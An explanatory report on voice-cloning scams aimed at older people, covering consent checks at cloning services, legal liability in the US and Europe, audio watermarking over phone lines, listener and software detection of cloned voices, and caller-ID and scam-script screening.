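ElevenLabs responded to the 2023 episode by putting cloning behind a paywall. PC Gamer reported that the company admitted this "won't always prevent abuse" but argued that it would make users less anonymous. The company now says it can trace any audio its models generate to the customer responsible. This helps police only if they have the audio, which they did in New Hampshire but seldom do after a family-emergency call. Once investigators have a suspect, account records could still show which voices the suspect copied and when. The records will be less useful if the suspect signed up with someone else's name and card.

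Suppose half the criminals who clone relatives' voices use commercial services, and strict consent checks at every one of those services would make half of that group give up cloning. Both proportions are guesses. Using the previous section's $22 million estimate of cloned-voice losses, the checks would affect $5.5 million a year, or 0.07% of what over-60s reported losing. Using the more generous $220 million estimate, they would affect $55 million, or 0.7%. Neither result allows for callers who switch to actors.

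Fraud against older people is therefore a fairly weak reason to demand consent checks. Better reasons are that voice actors have lost control of how their voices are used and that voters have received calls faking politicians' voices. Checks are also cheap for the companies to run, so even a small reduction in fraud may justify them.

### Who the law can reach

Using a cloned voice to trick an older person out of money over the phone is already fraud. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under robocall law. These rules apply to the caller, who may be abroad and unidentified, so campaigners have turned to the companies that supply the cloned voices.

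Regulators' main tool in the United States is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The complaint against Speechify argues that it is easy to show consumers can't avoid the injury, because the people whose voices users copy are not customers and have no way to opt out. It also argues that displaying a script check that doesn't verify anything is deceptive. Substantial injury looks harder to show, because the complaint relies on national fraud totals and a regulator would want to know how much of that loss involved Speechify.

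Speechify might invoke Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The federation argues that Speechify's software creates the speech rather than just hosting it. That argument looks strong, because a user supplies only a sentence and a voice clip, and the company's model produces new audio. But the federation was asking regulators to investigate, and an investigation would not by itself settle the legal question.

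The FTC could also write a specific rule. Its existing impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, covers people who pose as businesses or government agencies. That year the agency proposed extending it to people who pose as private individuals, and making suppliers liable if they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use their product for impersonation. Consumer Reports supported the idea and compared it to the duty the FTC already puts on companies to protect customers' data from criminals. The work then stalled. Biometric Update reported in August 2025 that Consumer Reports had delivered a petition with over 75,000 signatures asking the agency to resume it. In September 2026 the Consumer Federation of America published a model bill and joined a coalition letter that urged Congress to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud.

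Voice-likeness laws give people rights over imitations of themselves. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice and covers companies that offer a tool whose primary purpose is making unauthorised copies. A general cloning service can argue that its primary purpose is narration or dubbing. The NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right, was still before Congress in November 2026, according to Fora Soft. These laws suit performers better than fraud victims because the claim belongs to the person whose voice was copied, such as a grandson, and not to the grandmother who lost money to the scammer.

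European and British law approaches the problem mainly through data protection. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so a service that copies it on a stranger's word needs a lawful basis. Limebear notes that the right to have data erased extends to voice models, which helps only people who know that a clone exists. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people a right against digital imitations of their face and voice. English law has no general right of that kind, although the UK government raised the question in a 2024 consultation on copyright and AI. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an article for use in fraud only if the supplier knows it was designed or adapted for fraud or intends it to be used that way, so the Act would not cover a cloning service that was merely careless.

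There is some evidence that liability changes what companies offer. xAI sells voice cloning throughout the United States except in Illinois. It doesn't explain the exception, but the reason is very probably Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets individuals sue companies for collecting voiceprints without written consent.

### People who can't read the statement

Consent checks burden people who are losing their voices to illness or have already lost them. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles, often takes away speech. Some patients record themselves in time. Limebear describes Della Larsen, who was diagnosed in 2023 and recorded herself reading 30 children's books for her future grandchildren. Others start too late and have only home videos and old voicemails.

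Strict consent checks can shut out patients whose speech has changed. OpenAI rejects any recording that departs from its set sentence, which is hard to read exactly with slurred speech. Services that compare recordings are also a problem, because the patient's voice today may no longer resemble the voice in old videos. A relative can't step in, either. Speechify doesn't accept permission passed on by someone else, and ElevenLabs doesn't allow users to create a Professional Voice Clone of another person's voice, even if that person agrees (*Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*).

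The tick-box serves these patients best, so removing it everywhere would hurt them unless companies offered another route. An exception that anyone could claim by declaring an illness would be as easy to abuse as the tick-box. Staff would need to review each case, much as Respeecher's already do, and a clinic or speech therapist could confirm the diagnosis and the patient's wishes. Respeecher warns that its custom work can be expensive, which is a bigger problem for a patient than for a film studio. But few people need this route compared with the millions who use cloning services, and patients who can no longer speak can often still consent by signing, typing or nodding.

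## What can a watermark in synthetic speech do during a phone call?

A watermark in synthetic speech can currently do almost nothing during a phone call. It can warn the person on the line only if the criminal's cloning tool added it, the signal survives the phone network, and a device checks the call for it. No major phone company or handset maker is known to check. Watermarks are more useful after the call, when someone has a recording and wants to know which service produced the voice.

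### How AudioSeal marks a voice

AudioSeal, a free watermarking system from Meta, is among the best documented. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes its two neural networks, which were trained together. The first, the generator, takes finished speech *s* and computes a much fainter sound *δ* of the same length. The marked speech is *s* + *δ*. Because the generator only adds a sound to existing speech, a company can place it after any cloning model.

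The other network, the detector, takes in sound at 16,000 samples per second and gives each sample a score *D* between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the mark is probably present at that instant.

During training, the researchers gave the generator one-second pieces of speech and then damaged the marked result. They swapped random stretches for silence, other speech or the unmarked original, which taught the detector to find where a mark starts and stops. They also applied an edit such as noise, echo or filtering, which pushed the generator towards marks that survive it. Then they adjusted both networks to make this total as small as possible:

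*L* = 10 × *L*(detection) + 10 × *L*(loudness) + *L*(message) + smaller audibility terms

The detection term is an average penalty over all samples. The penalty is −log *D* where the mark is present and −log(1 − *D*) where it is absent, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. For a marked sample, the penalty is 0.01 if the score *D* is 0.99 and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The loudness term compares the watermark with the speech in each frequency band and each short stretch of time. It relies on masking, in which a louder sound hides a fainter one that occurs at the same moment and at a similar pitch. In a listening test, marked speech scored 77 out of 100 for quality and the originals scored 80.

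The message term covers an optional 16-bit number that the generator can hide in the mark, for example to identify the version of the model that made the speech.

To judge a whole clip, the software averages the scores and flags the clip if the average passes a threshold, 0.5 by default. The operator can test the detector on a large set of unmarked clips and raise the threshold until it wrongly flags only, say, one in 1,000 (a false-positive rate of 0.1%). With a higher threshold, the detector also misses more marked clips.

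### Loudness, survival and message length

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but also easier to hear. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that hides data in live phone speech. Raising the system's strength setting from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the share of bits recovered from clean speech from 92% to at least 94%, but slightly lowered a standard speech-quality score, from 4.44 to 4.25.

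*MelShield* (2026), a paper on another watermark, notes that a longer message usually needs a stronger signal, which can spoil the sound or make decoding less reliable. A longer message is also more likely to contain an error. If each bit has a 98% chance of arriving correctly, all 16 bits of a message arrive correctly only 72% of the time.

But short messages cause trouble too, because unmarked audio can match one by chance. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, set a limit of one in a million on the chance that unmarked audio would match an expected message. A 16-bit message can't meet that limit even if the software requires a perfect match, because random bits match one time in 65,536. A 20-bit message would just meet it with no errors allowed. A 40-bit message would meet it with up to five bits wrong, which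 is far more practical on a bad line.

### What a phone line does to the mark

Many phone calls still carry sound at 8,000 samples a second, which leaves out everything above 4,000 Hz. AudioSeal works at 16,000. Rabhi and colleagues argue that it and similar systems don't suit live calls because of this mismatch and because they need at least a second of sound at a time. That delay is a problem for someone who wants to mark their own speech as they talk, but much less of one for a scam warning. The Martinez call lasted five and a half hours, and a warning three seconds in would have been early enough.

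In their main test of AudioSeal, San Roman and colleagues used 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. The detector found an average of 98% of the marks across 15 conditions and wrongly flagged an average of 4% of the unmarked clips. Compressing the audio as MP3 or AAC caused no errors. With white noise, the detector found only 86% of the marks, and the false alarm rate was 4%. With one harsh filter, it wrongly flagged 60% of the unmarked clips.

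Those figures are a best case, because the researchers picked the most accurate threshold separately for each kind of damage. A phone couldn't do that without information about what had happened to the sound before it arrived. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) used the fixed default threshold and found that routine edits substantially weakened AudioSeal's detection. However, its samples were generated sound effects, such as office noise, and detection might work better on speech.

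An October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues tested seven configurations of four audio watermarks against ten kinds of processing, including MP3 and AAC compression, added noise, and resampling to the 8 kHz telephone rate and back. AudioSeal best balanced quality, robustness and computing requirements. The benchmark used only 40 speech clips and six music clips and tested ordinary file distribution, so it provides little evidence about live calls.

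Two other 2026 studies tested conditions closer to a phone call. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) used 72 clips of telephone speech. The system normally places most of its mark between 2,153 and 7,321 Hz, a range that holds only 4.5% of the energy in telephone speech. Software verified the mark in 94% of the unprocessed clips, 86% after MP3 compression and 72% after OGG compression. When the researchers moved the mark down to between 345 and 3,618 Hz, the software verified it in all 72 clips under all eight kinds of processing, but sound quality was somewhat worse.

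A watermark can survive a phone line if its designers plan for that, but somebody has to choose the phone version when the speech is generated. A cloning service doesn't know whether a customer's audio will end up in an audiobook or a phone call, and it has little reason to accept worse sound for every customer just in case.

The other study, *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), marks a genuine caller's speech instead of a synthetic voice, but the mark has to get through the same network. The researchers passed marked speech through several codecs, the programs that compress sound for a call.

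| Processing | System | Marks found | Unmarked or fake sound accepted as marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC file compression | AudioSeal | 100% | 0% |
| White noise | AudioSeal | 86% | 4% |
| G.711, the traditional landline codec | Ultrasound Watermark | 98% | 19% |
| Opus, an internet-call codec, at 96 kbit/s | Ultrasound Watermark | 97% | 20% |
| Opus at 48 kbit/s | Ultrasound Watermark | 8% | 50% |
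| Speex, an older internet codec, at 16 kbit/s | Ultrasound Watermark | 6% | 1% |

The codec did not cause the 19% error rate for G.711, since the rate was the same with no compression. But heavier compression almost erased the mark. Mobile networks mostly use other codecs, from the AMR and EVS families, which typically run at well under 48 kbit/s. The Ultrasound Watermark mark almost completely failed to survive AAC, while AudioSeal's survived it without error, so results for one watermark are a poor guide to another.

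Room acoustics can also affect a watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that its watermarks held up moderately well under added noise but poorly under reverberation, the echo of a voice off nearby walls.

### Multiplying the chances

A warning depends on three things going right in turn, so its probability is a product:

P(warning) = P(the tool adds a mark) × P(the mark survives the call) × P(something on the line looks for it)

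Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Nobody has measured any of them for real scam calls, so the numbers below are guesses that illustrate the calculation. If, as in the previous section, half the criminals who clone relatives' voices use commercial services, and 60% of those use a service that adds a mark, the first probability is 0.3. The mark might survive 80% of calls, which is a generous guess for a watermark that nobody designed for phones.

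| Situation | Marked | Survives | Looked for | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Half of all calls checked | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Half checked, and the mark always survives | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Every call checked | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 24% |
| Every call checked, and every commercial service adds marks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 40% |

A perfect watermark would add only three percentage points to the second row. Most research goes into making watermarks survive, but the other two probabilities keep the result low. Even the last row can't exceed 50%, because half the criminals in the example use open-weight models or other tools outside any company's control.

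Applying a 12% chance to the $22 million estimate of cloned-voice losses gives $2.6 million a year in prevented losses, or 0.03% of what people over 60 reported losing in 2025. The generous $220 million estimate gives $26 million, or 0.3%. Both figures assume that everyone who gets a warning acts on it.

If warnings began to work, cloned voices would become less likely to carry a watermark, because criminals would have a reason to choose tools that don't add one. Calls to older adults are also probably less likely than other calls to be checked for a watermark, because more older adults use landlines. A landline handset can't run a detector, so the phone company would have to run it for them.

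### Who would be listening?

Modern phones are fast enough to check for a watermark during a call. On the nine phone models that Hao and colleagues timed, their detector needed between 1 and 22 milliseconds for each 200 milliseconds of sound. False alarms are a bigger worry. If a detector wrongly flags one unmarked call in 1,000, a household that gets five calls a day would have a false alarm about every 200 days, and most households would never get a cloned call for it to catch. Different companies also use different watermarks. A phone that checked for ten of them, each with the same error rate, would raise a false alarm about every 20 days.

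In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, no unmarked clip scored above 0.24 on AudioSeal, against a threshold of 0.8. The benchmark had only 46 independent clips, however, so the result is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 8%. The true rate might be much lower, but current tests are too small to show it. The researchers calculate that showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,688 clips without a false positive.

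A correct detection can also mislead people. The watermark shows that software made the voice, but many honest calls use synthetic voices, including pharmacy reminders and calls from people with ALS who have lost their speech. A warning that the voice is synthetic is very useful to someone who thinks they are talking to their grandson, but people who also get it on appointment reminders will learn to ignore it.

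Checking calls widely also conflicts with keeping the watermark secure. San Roman and colleagues found that the more an adversary knows about a watermark, the more easily they can remove it, and they recommend keeping the detector confidential. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 types of attack and found that none withstood them all. A detector installed on millions of handsets won't stay confidential for long. A phone company could keep one on its own servers, but it would have to analyse the audio of its customers' conversations, which it couldn't do for calls made through encrypted apps.

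### Marking the genuine caller instead

Ultrasound Watermark and CallShield mark honest callers, so they don't depend on criminals using a tool that adds marks. In CallShield, two people who trust each other exchange a secret key in advance. During a call, the phones use marks hidden in the speech to prove that the caller's phone holds the key. On recorded phone conversations with simulated line damage, the check succeeded more than 95% of the time, and no caller without the key got through. The check took 63 seconds on average.

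Hao and colleagues use a phone's speaker and microphone to track the caller's mouth movements with ultrasound, and tie the watermark to those movements. When they paired replayed or synthetic speech with the mouth movements of a different person saying the same sentence, the system accepted 30% to 37% of the clips as genuine. Attackers with full access to the detector could get almost any clip accepted, but their method was too slow for a live call.

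In either system, both people on the call need the software. The larger problem is that a call with no mark would be hard to interpret, since almost every call would lack one at first. Scammers often pose as a grandson calling from a police station or a borrowed phone, and a real grandson's call from there would probably have no mark either.

### Tracing a recording afterwards

Tracing can happen after the call, so the third probability in the chain doesn't apply. It requires a recording, such as a voicemail the scammer left.

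Whether software can read a watermark depends heavily on the quality of the recording. Wen and colleagues played watermarked speech through a laptop speaker and re-recorded it from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. For seven of the nine watermarks, software then recovered the hidden bits about as accurately as guessing. The other two held up at 0.5 metres, but at the longer distances most schemes recovered fewer than 60% of their bits. These figures are rough because the study used only five samples per watermark. Still, a voicemail file saved from the phone is likely to be much better evidence than a neighbour's recording of a call on speaker.

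A detected mark first identifies the company or model. Identifying the customer takes a longer message in the mark or good records. In San Roman and colleagues' test, AudioSeal identified the right model version out of 10,000 for 56% of the edited clips. It attributed 12% of the clips it detected to the wrong version. That error rate might be tolerable for a company studying misuse of its own products, but it would be alarming if the marks identified customers and police were about to act on them.

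Sixteen bits also allow only 65,536 different messages. When Kazempourradi and colleagues gave random 16-bit keys to 200 files, two files got the same key. A large cloning service would need a longer message, or would have to combine the watermark with its logs of who generated what and when.

Police can conclude very little if they find no watermark. The voice could be human, it could come from a tool that adds no watermark, or the watermark could have been lost in transmission.

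### What the marking laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", but the Act doesn't specify a technique or a minimum detection rate.

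The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and it has since been formally judged adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. A separate part of Article 50 requires people who use AI to publish deepfakes to label them, which a fraudster won't do.

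California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day, 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it covers providers of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the audio, images and video their systems make. Where feasible, the disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A 16-bit watermark is far too small to hold this information unless its bits point to a record kept elsewhere. Providers must also give users the option to include a label that people can easily notice.

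The California law requires each provider to offer a public detection tool that can read the provider's own hidden disclosures. Someone with a suspicious voicemail might therefore have to try one company's tool after another. Small cloning services fall below the law's user threshold, which makes them a natural choice for a criminal who wants to avoid a mark.

A further rule starts on 1 January 2027. It will bar platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't place the required disclosures, according to CalMatters' summary of the amending bill. This could apply to sites that distribute open-weight models, although whoever downloads a model still decides how to run it. The details may change again, since in August lawmakers were already considering rewriting several of the requirements, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

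Neither law requires phone companies or handset makers to look for watermarks during a call. The duties fall mainly on companies that make or distribute generative systems, so the laws could raise the first probability in the chain while leaving the third close to zero.

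## Can a listener or a phone tell that a voice is cloned?

Listeners can't reliably tell that a voice is cloned. People who know that some of the voices they hear are synthetic recognise a good clone roughly 60 to 70% of the time, and they mistake real voices for fakes about as often as they miss fakes. The best software does far better on clean recordings, but it is less accurate on phone audio and on clones made with voice models that weren't in its training data. Nearly all calls are honest, so even if every phone had a good detector, most of the alarms would be false. Tools that check the caller's number or detect a scammer's script cover more scams, because they also work when the scammer uses an actor instead of a clone.

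### What listeners get right

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports two experiments using clones of 220 people's voices made with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool. In the first, 304 listeners, who weren't told that AI was involved, heard pairs of short clips with different words and decided whether one person had spoken both. When both clips were real recordings of the same person, the median listener answered "same person" 100% of the time. The median was 83% when one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, and 11% when the clips were real recordings of two people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply answering "same person" to everything.

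That 11% looks odd given that actors have fooled relatives in grandparent scams for years. This is probably because the listeners in the experiment had two voices to compare and nothing at stake, whereas a grandmother on the phone can compare the caller only with her memory of the real voice.

In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This might help, but it also keeps the victim on the line. Hanging up and calling the relative is a much better test.

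Practice makes listeners slightly better at spotting fake voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 voice systems and learned the right answer after each one. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than fifteen, then levelled off. Overall, players caught 71% of the fakes but only 61% of those from commercial services. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports no improvement from brief listening training.

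The players also mistook 36% of the real recordings for fakes, compared with 27% in the 2021 version of the game. Müller and Choong conclude that people are losing trust in real speech, but the comparison is loose because the two versions drew their real recordings from different collections. Still, if listeners reject a third of real voices, telling older people to listen for signs of AI could lead some of them to hang up on a grandson who does need help.

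Scam calls don't sound like sentences read aloud for a laboratory, so *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners on the opening lines of fake bank, tax, lottery and prize calls. Human speakers recorded eight clips, and synthetic voices read the same words in eight more. The 22 listeners got 37.5% right. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but 50% is not the right benchmark because listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. More tellingly, listeners were about as likely to suspect a human voice as a synthetic one.

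Many listeners took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, but the human and synthetic versions contained the same scripted hesitations. Listeners who had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16 clips, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. The synthetic voices were generic, so the results apply more to calls from a fake bank than to calls from a fake grandson.

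### Are older listeners easier to fool?

Listeners can probably tell to some extent. Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, compared 58 people aged 22 to 38 with 60 people aged 54 to 79. Each listener heard sentences from ten human speakers and ten of Google's synthetic voices, and the older group was worse at telling the human voices from the synthetic ones.

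The older group was still worse at spotting AI speech when the researchers removed everything above 4,000 Hz, which a traditional phone line also leaves out. This suggests that hearing loss doesn't fully explain the gap, although ageing ears lose high-pitched sounds first and synthetic speech tends to have less detail there. In a second experiment, people who were good at recognising emotion from tone of voice, which older adults tend to find harder, were also better at spotting AI speech. The synthetic voices were stock ones, not clones, and the study excluded people who use hearing aids.

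The other studies contradict this less than they seem to. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age in either experiment, but their listeners averaged 35, and few can have been over 60, though the oldest was 77. Müller and Choong found no trend with age either, but their analysis stops at 49, and older players did worse in the 2021 version of their game. AARP mentions a 2025 British study in which people detected AI images and cloned voices only 51% of the time and older adults did worse, though that result combines images with sound.

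Younger listeners are also bad at recognizing cloned voices, so age matters less than it might seem. A 30-year-old who misses four clones in ten also needs another way to check.

Fewer studies have tested people with hearing loss. In *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), 80 people watched videos of someone talking and judged whether each was authentic. When only the sound was fake, the 15 hard-of-hearing participants caught 90% of the fakes, the same as people with normal hearing, while cochlear implant users caught 79%. Participants with any hearing loss wrongly rejected 30% of the authentic videos, compared with 11% for hearing participants. A phone call has no picture, so these results may overstate how well people who rely on lip-reading would detect a cloned voice on a call.

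### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments used strangers' voices. Nobody has yet run a large test of whether parents can tell their own children's voices from clones. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and close friends, so a clone that fools a stranger might not fool a parent. But CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, studied imitations of celebrities and found that listeners relied more on their feelings about the speaker than on the sound. If that is also true of families, familiarity could make people easier to fool.

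*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), the closest thing to a direct test, recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and placed a scam call to the other from what looked like the usual number. The calls were highly persuasive, but with so few pairs and a trusted number on the screen, it's impossible to say how much of the effect came from the voice.

Listening tests also lack the fear that a real scam call can cause. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voice their full attention, which a victim rarely can. In a large survey experiment cited by *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on a detection system, listeners spotted AI callers about 70% of the time, yet more than 36% complied with them in emotionally charged scenarios. A bad phone line makes a cloned voice harder to detect, because it hides detail and gives anything odd about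 the voice an innocent explanation.

### How a detector judges a voice

Engineers train a detector on many recordings labeled real or synthetic. In a common design, a general speech model turns each moment of sound into a list of numbers, and a smaller network learns which patterns in those numbers go with synthetic speech. The network gives each clip a score, and the operator sets an alarm threshold. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real voices flagged.

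Developers don't specify which features the network should look for. It might learn something general, such as the way cloning models tend to smooth out the quirks of an individual voice, which Sun and colleagues describe as a lasting weakness of synthetic speech. Or it might learn a faint trace left by one company's software, in which case it will miss voices made with another company's software.

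Tests on new voices suggest that much of what detectors learn is specific to their training data. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), two detectors had equal error rates of 8 to 9% on ASVspoof 5, a standard academic test, but 31 to 33% on newer voices from models that build speech out of discrete units. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) found high error rates across 14 datasets whenever a detector faced material unlike its training data.

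Commercial detectors do much better, at least on clean audio. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* scores detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them synthetic, and keeps the answers private. In June 2026 all nine open-source detectors scored between 48% and 63%, and one of them flagged every clip as fake. By October the top system had misclassified three clips, and 13 of the 28 systems scored above 95%. The top system belongs to Neural Defend, whose staff wrote up the result (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*).

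A phone probably won't match the benchmark result of three mistakes in 4,524. Vendors now run their own detectors on the test files and send in the answers, so Podonos doesn't see what produced them. The real speech comes from well-known public collections of people reading aloud, and a vendor may well have trained on some of it. Podonos also threw out any synthetic clip that software couldn't transcribe, which is sensible for a benchmark but would exclude most sobbing. Some commercial detectors don't accept short recordings. Reality Defender's rejected every clip under a second and a half, which is longer than a panicked "Mom?"

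### What a phone line does to a detector

Phone networks compress speech to save capacity, which can remove the traces of synthesis that a detector looks for or leave traces that it mistakes for synthesis. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) measured the effect of compression on a simple detector that uses 36 acoustic features. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test audio was compressed differently from the training audio.

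Neural detectors start out better but have the same problem. The table shows one detector's equal error rates, from *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026).

| Test set | Original audio | 24 kbit/s | 12 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, laboratory speech | 0.3% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| In-the-Wild, clips found online | 8.3% | 10.9% | 25.1% |
| FoR | 11.4% | 24.5% | 35.8% |

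The compression was MP3, AAC or Opus, which phone networks mostly don't use, but mobile calls often run at 12 to 24 kbit/s. Podonos has prepared two versions of its test with real telephone codecs but had published no results for them by the end of October, so the high commercial scores don't yet cover phone calls.

Better training data narrows the gap. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* reports that training on synthetic speech sent through phone networks improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on a real-world benchmark compared with conventional training data, a bigger gain than larger models gave. Any company that wanted to put a detector on phone lines could do the same, but it would have to keep updating the training data as voice models and phone codecs change.

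Detection will get harder because some new voice models are built on neural codecs, which can also compress ordinary speech. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* warns that a detector trained to recognise the traces of such a codec is more likely to flag a real caller's voice as cloned if their phone service uses the same codec.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of those calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 that use a cloned voice and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. About one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

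A household that gets five calls a day would have a false alarm about every 20 days and a cloned call about every five and a half years. Cloned calls are probably even rarer than that. If one call in 100,000 were cloned, only about one alarm in a thousand would be true.

The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other detectors and other ways of using them:

| Detector and use, per million calls | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
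|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 1% flagged, every call | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Pindrop's error rates in the Podonos test, every call | 96 | 61,994 | 1 in 645 |
| Neural Defend's error rates in the same test, every call | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 95% caught, 1% flagged, unknown callers only | 95 | 1,999 | 1 in 22 |
| As above, and a script checker must agree | 76 | 20 | 4 in 5 |

The last two rows assume that one call in five comes from a number outside the contact list and that every cloned call does. The script checker is hypothetical and is assumed to recognise 80% of scams, wrongly flag 1% of honest calls, and make its mistakes independently of the voice detector. Real tools' mistakes would overlap more, so the result of four in five is too optimistic. But it shows why limiting which calls are checked and requiring a second piece of evidence can help more than a better detector.

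The benchmark error rates are also per clip, but a phone has to classify whole calls. The Podonos clips average about five seconds, so five minutes of a caller's speech is around 60 clips. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per clip, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 6% if the errors are independent. The true figure is between 0.1% and 6%, because a voice that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger others. Averaging over the whole call would reduce these errors, but two sobbed lines from a clone could then be missed among several hours of a human kidnapper's voice.

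A detector is much more useful when many of the recordings it checks are clones. If police think a suspicious voicemail is equally likely to be real or cloned, an alarm from the detector in the first row is right 99% of the time, assuming it works as well on that recording. Detectors are therefore a reasonable tool for investigators, and for checking the few calls that are already suspicious for some other reason.

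### Checking the number instead of the voice

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the US call-signing system, the phone company where a call starts gives it one of three ratings. The highest means the company knows the customer and knows they are allowed to use the number. The middle one means it knows the customer but not whether they are allowed to use the number, and the lowest means it is passing on a call from somewhere else. According to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), the system doesn't authenticate caller IDs, because it leaves that judgement to the phone companies.

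The signature also gets lost on some calls. It travels with calls over internet-based networks, but older switching equipment can't carry it, so a call that crosses such equipment arrives with no signature for the receiving company to verify. Rabhi and colleagues cite a 2025 fact sheet from the US telecoms regulator on closing this gap.

If the system worked perfectly, it would stop a scammer from showing the grandson's own number, which would remove the most convincing version of the call, the one in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* But the caller in Martinez showed an unfamiliar local number, and anyone can legitimately rent one. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with a green "V" and the words "Verified Number" under the caller ID. The mark helped people decide to trust the call but gave no information about what the caller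 wanted, so it could make a scammer with a rented number more believable.

Phone companies can also block calls that come in from abroad while displaying a domestic number. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, expects companies to block foreign calls that falsely display a British landline number. Calls showing mobile numbers are harder to screen, because British customers travelling abroad legitimately call from their British numbers. In the United States, many companies run foreign call centres that legitimately show American numbers, so a complete block would stop many customer service calls. Scammers can also switch to internet phone services whose calls enter the network inside the country.

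This kind of blocking has two big advantages for older people. It protects landlines, and the customer doesn't have to do anything. Lists of known scam numbers have the same advantages but catch less, because scammers rarely reuse numbers.

Some iPhones and Google phones can screen unknown callers with an automated assistant that asks who is calling and why, then displays the answer before the owner picks up. This should deter automated callers and gangs that rely on volume. Its effect on family-emergency scams is less clear, because a scammer can answer, "Grandma, it's me, I've had an accident." But the grandmother sees the claim in writing and has a few seconds to call her grandson before she hears anyone cry. Screening also delays a real grandson who is calling from a hospital phone.

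The number of blocked calls is weak evidence that any of these measures works, because most blocked calls would not have led to a loss. To know how much money the measures save, a phone company would have to compare losses among customers who have the protection with losses among similar customers who don't.

### Listening for the script

Software can also check what the caller says for the typical scam pattern of threats, demands for secrecy and requests for payment. This approach covers callers posing as banks, tech support or government agencies as well as relatives.

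Scam tactics unfold over time, which makes an early warning possible. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) tests software that reads call transcripts and tries to forecast a payment demand. In one example, a fake customer-service agent chats about a shopping app and offers a coupon. One of the three scores given for each line climbed from 0.30 to 0.99 two lines before the caller mentioned a payment. In another example, the caller immediately says that the victim's son is being held abroad and demands a million yuan. The same score was 0.00 when the demand came and 0.04 afterwards.

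So a fake kidnapping is hard to forecast, but it should be much easier to recognise once the caller has made the demand. A late warning is still useful for this scam. An alert ten minutes into the Martinez call would have come before any money was sent.

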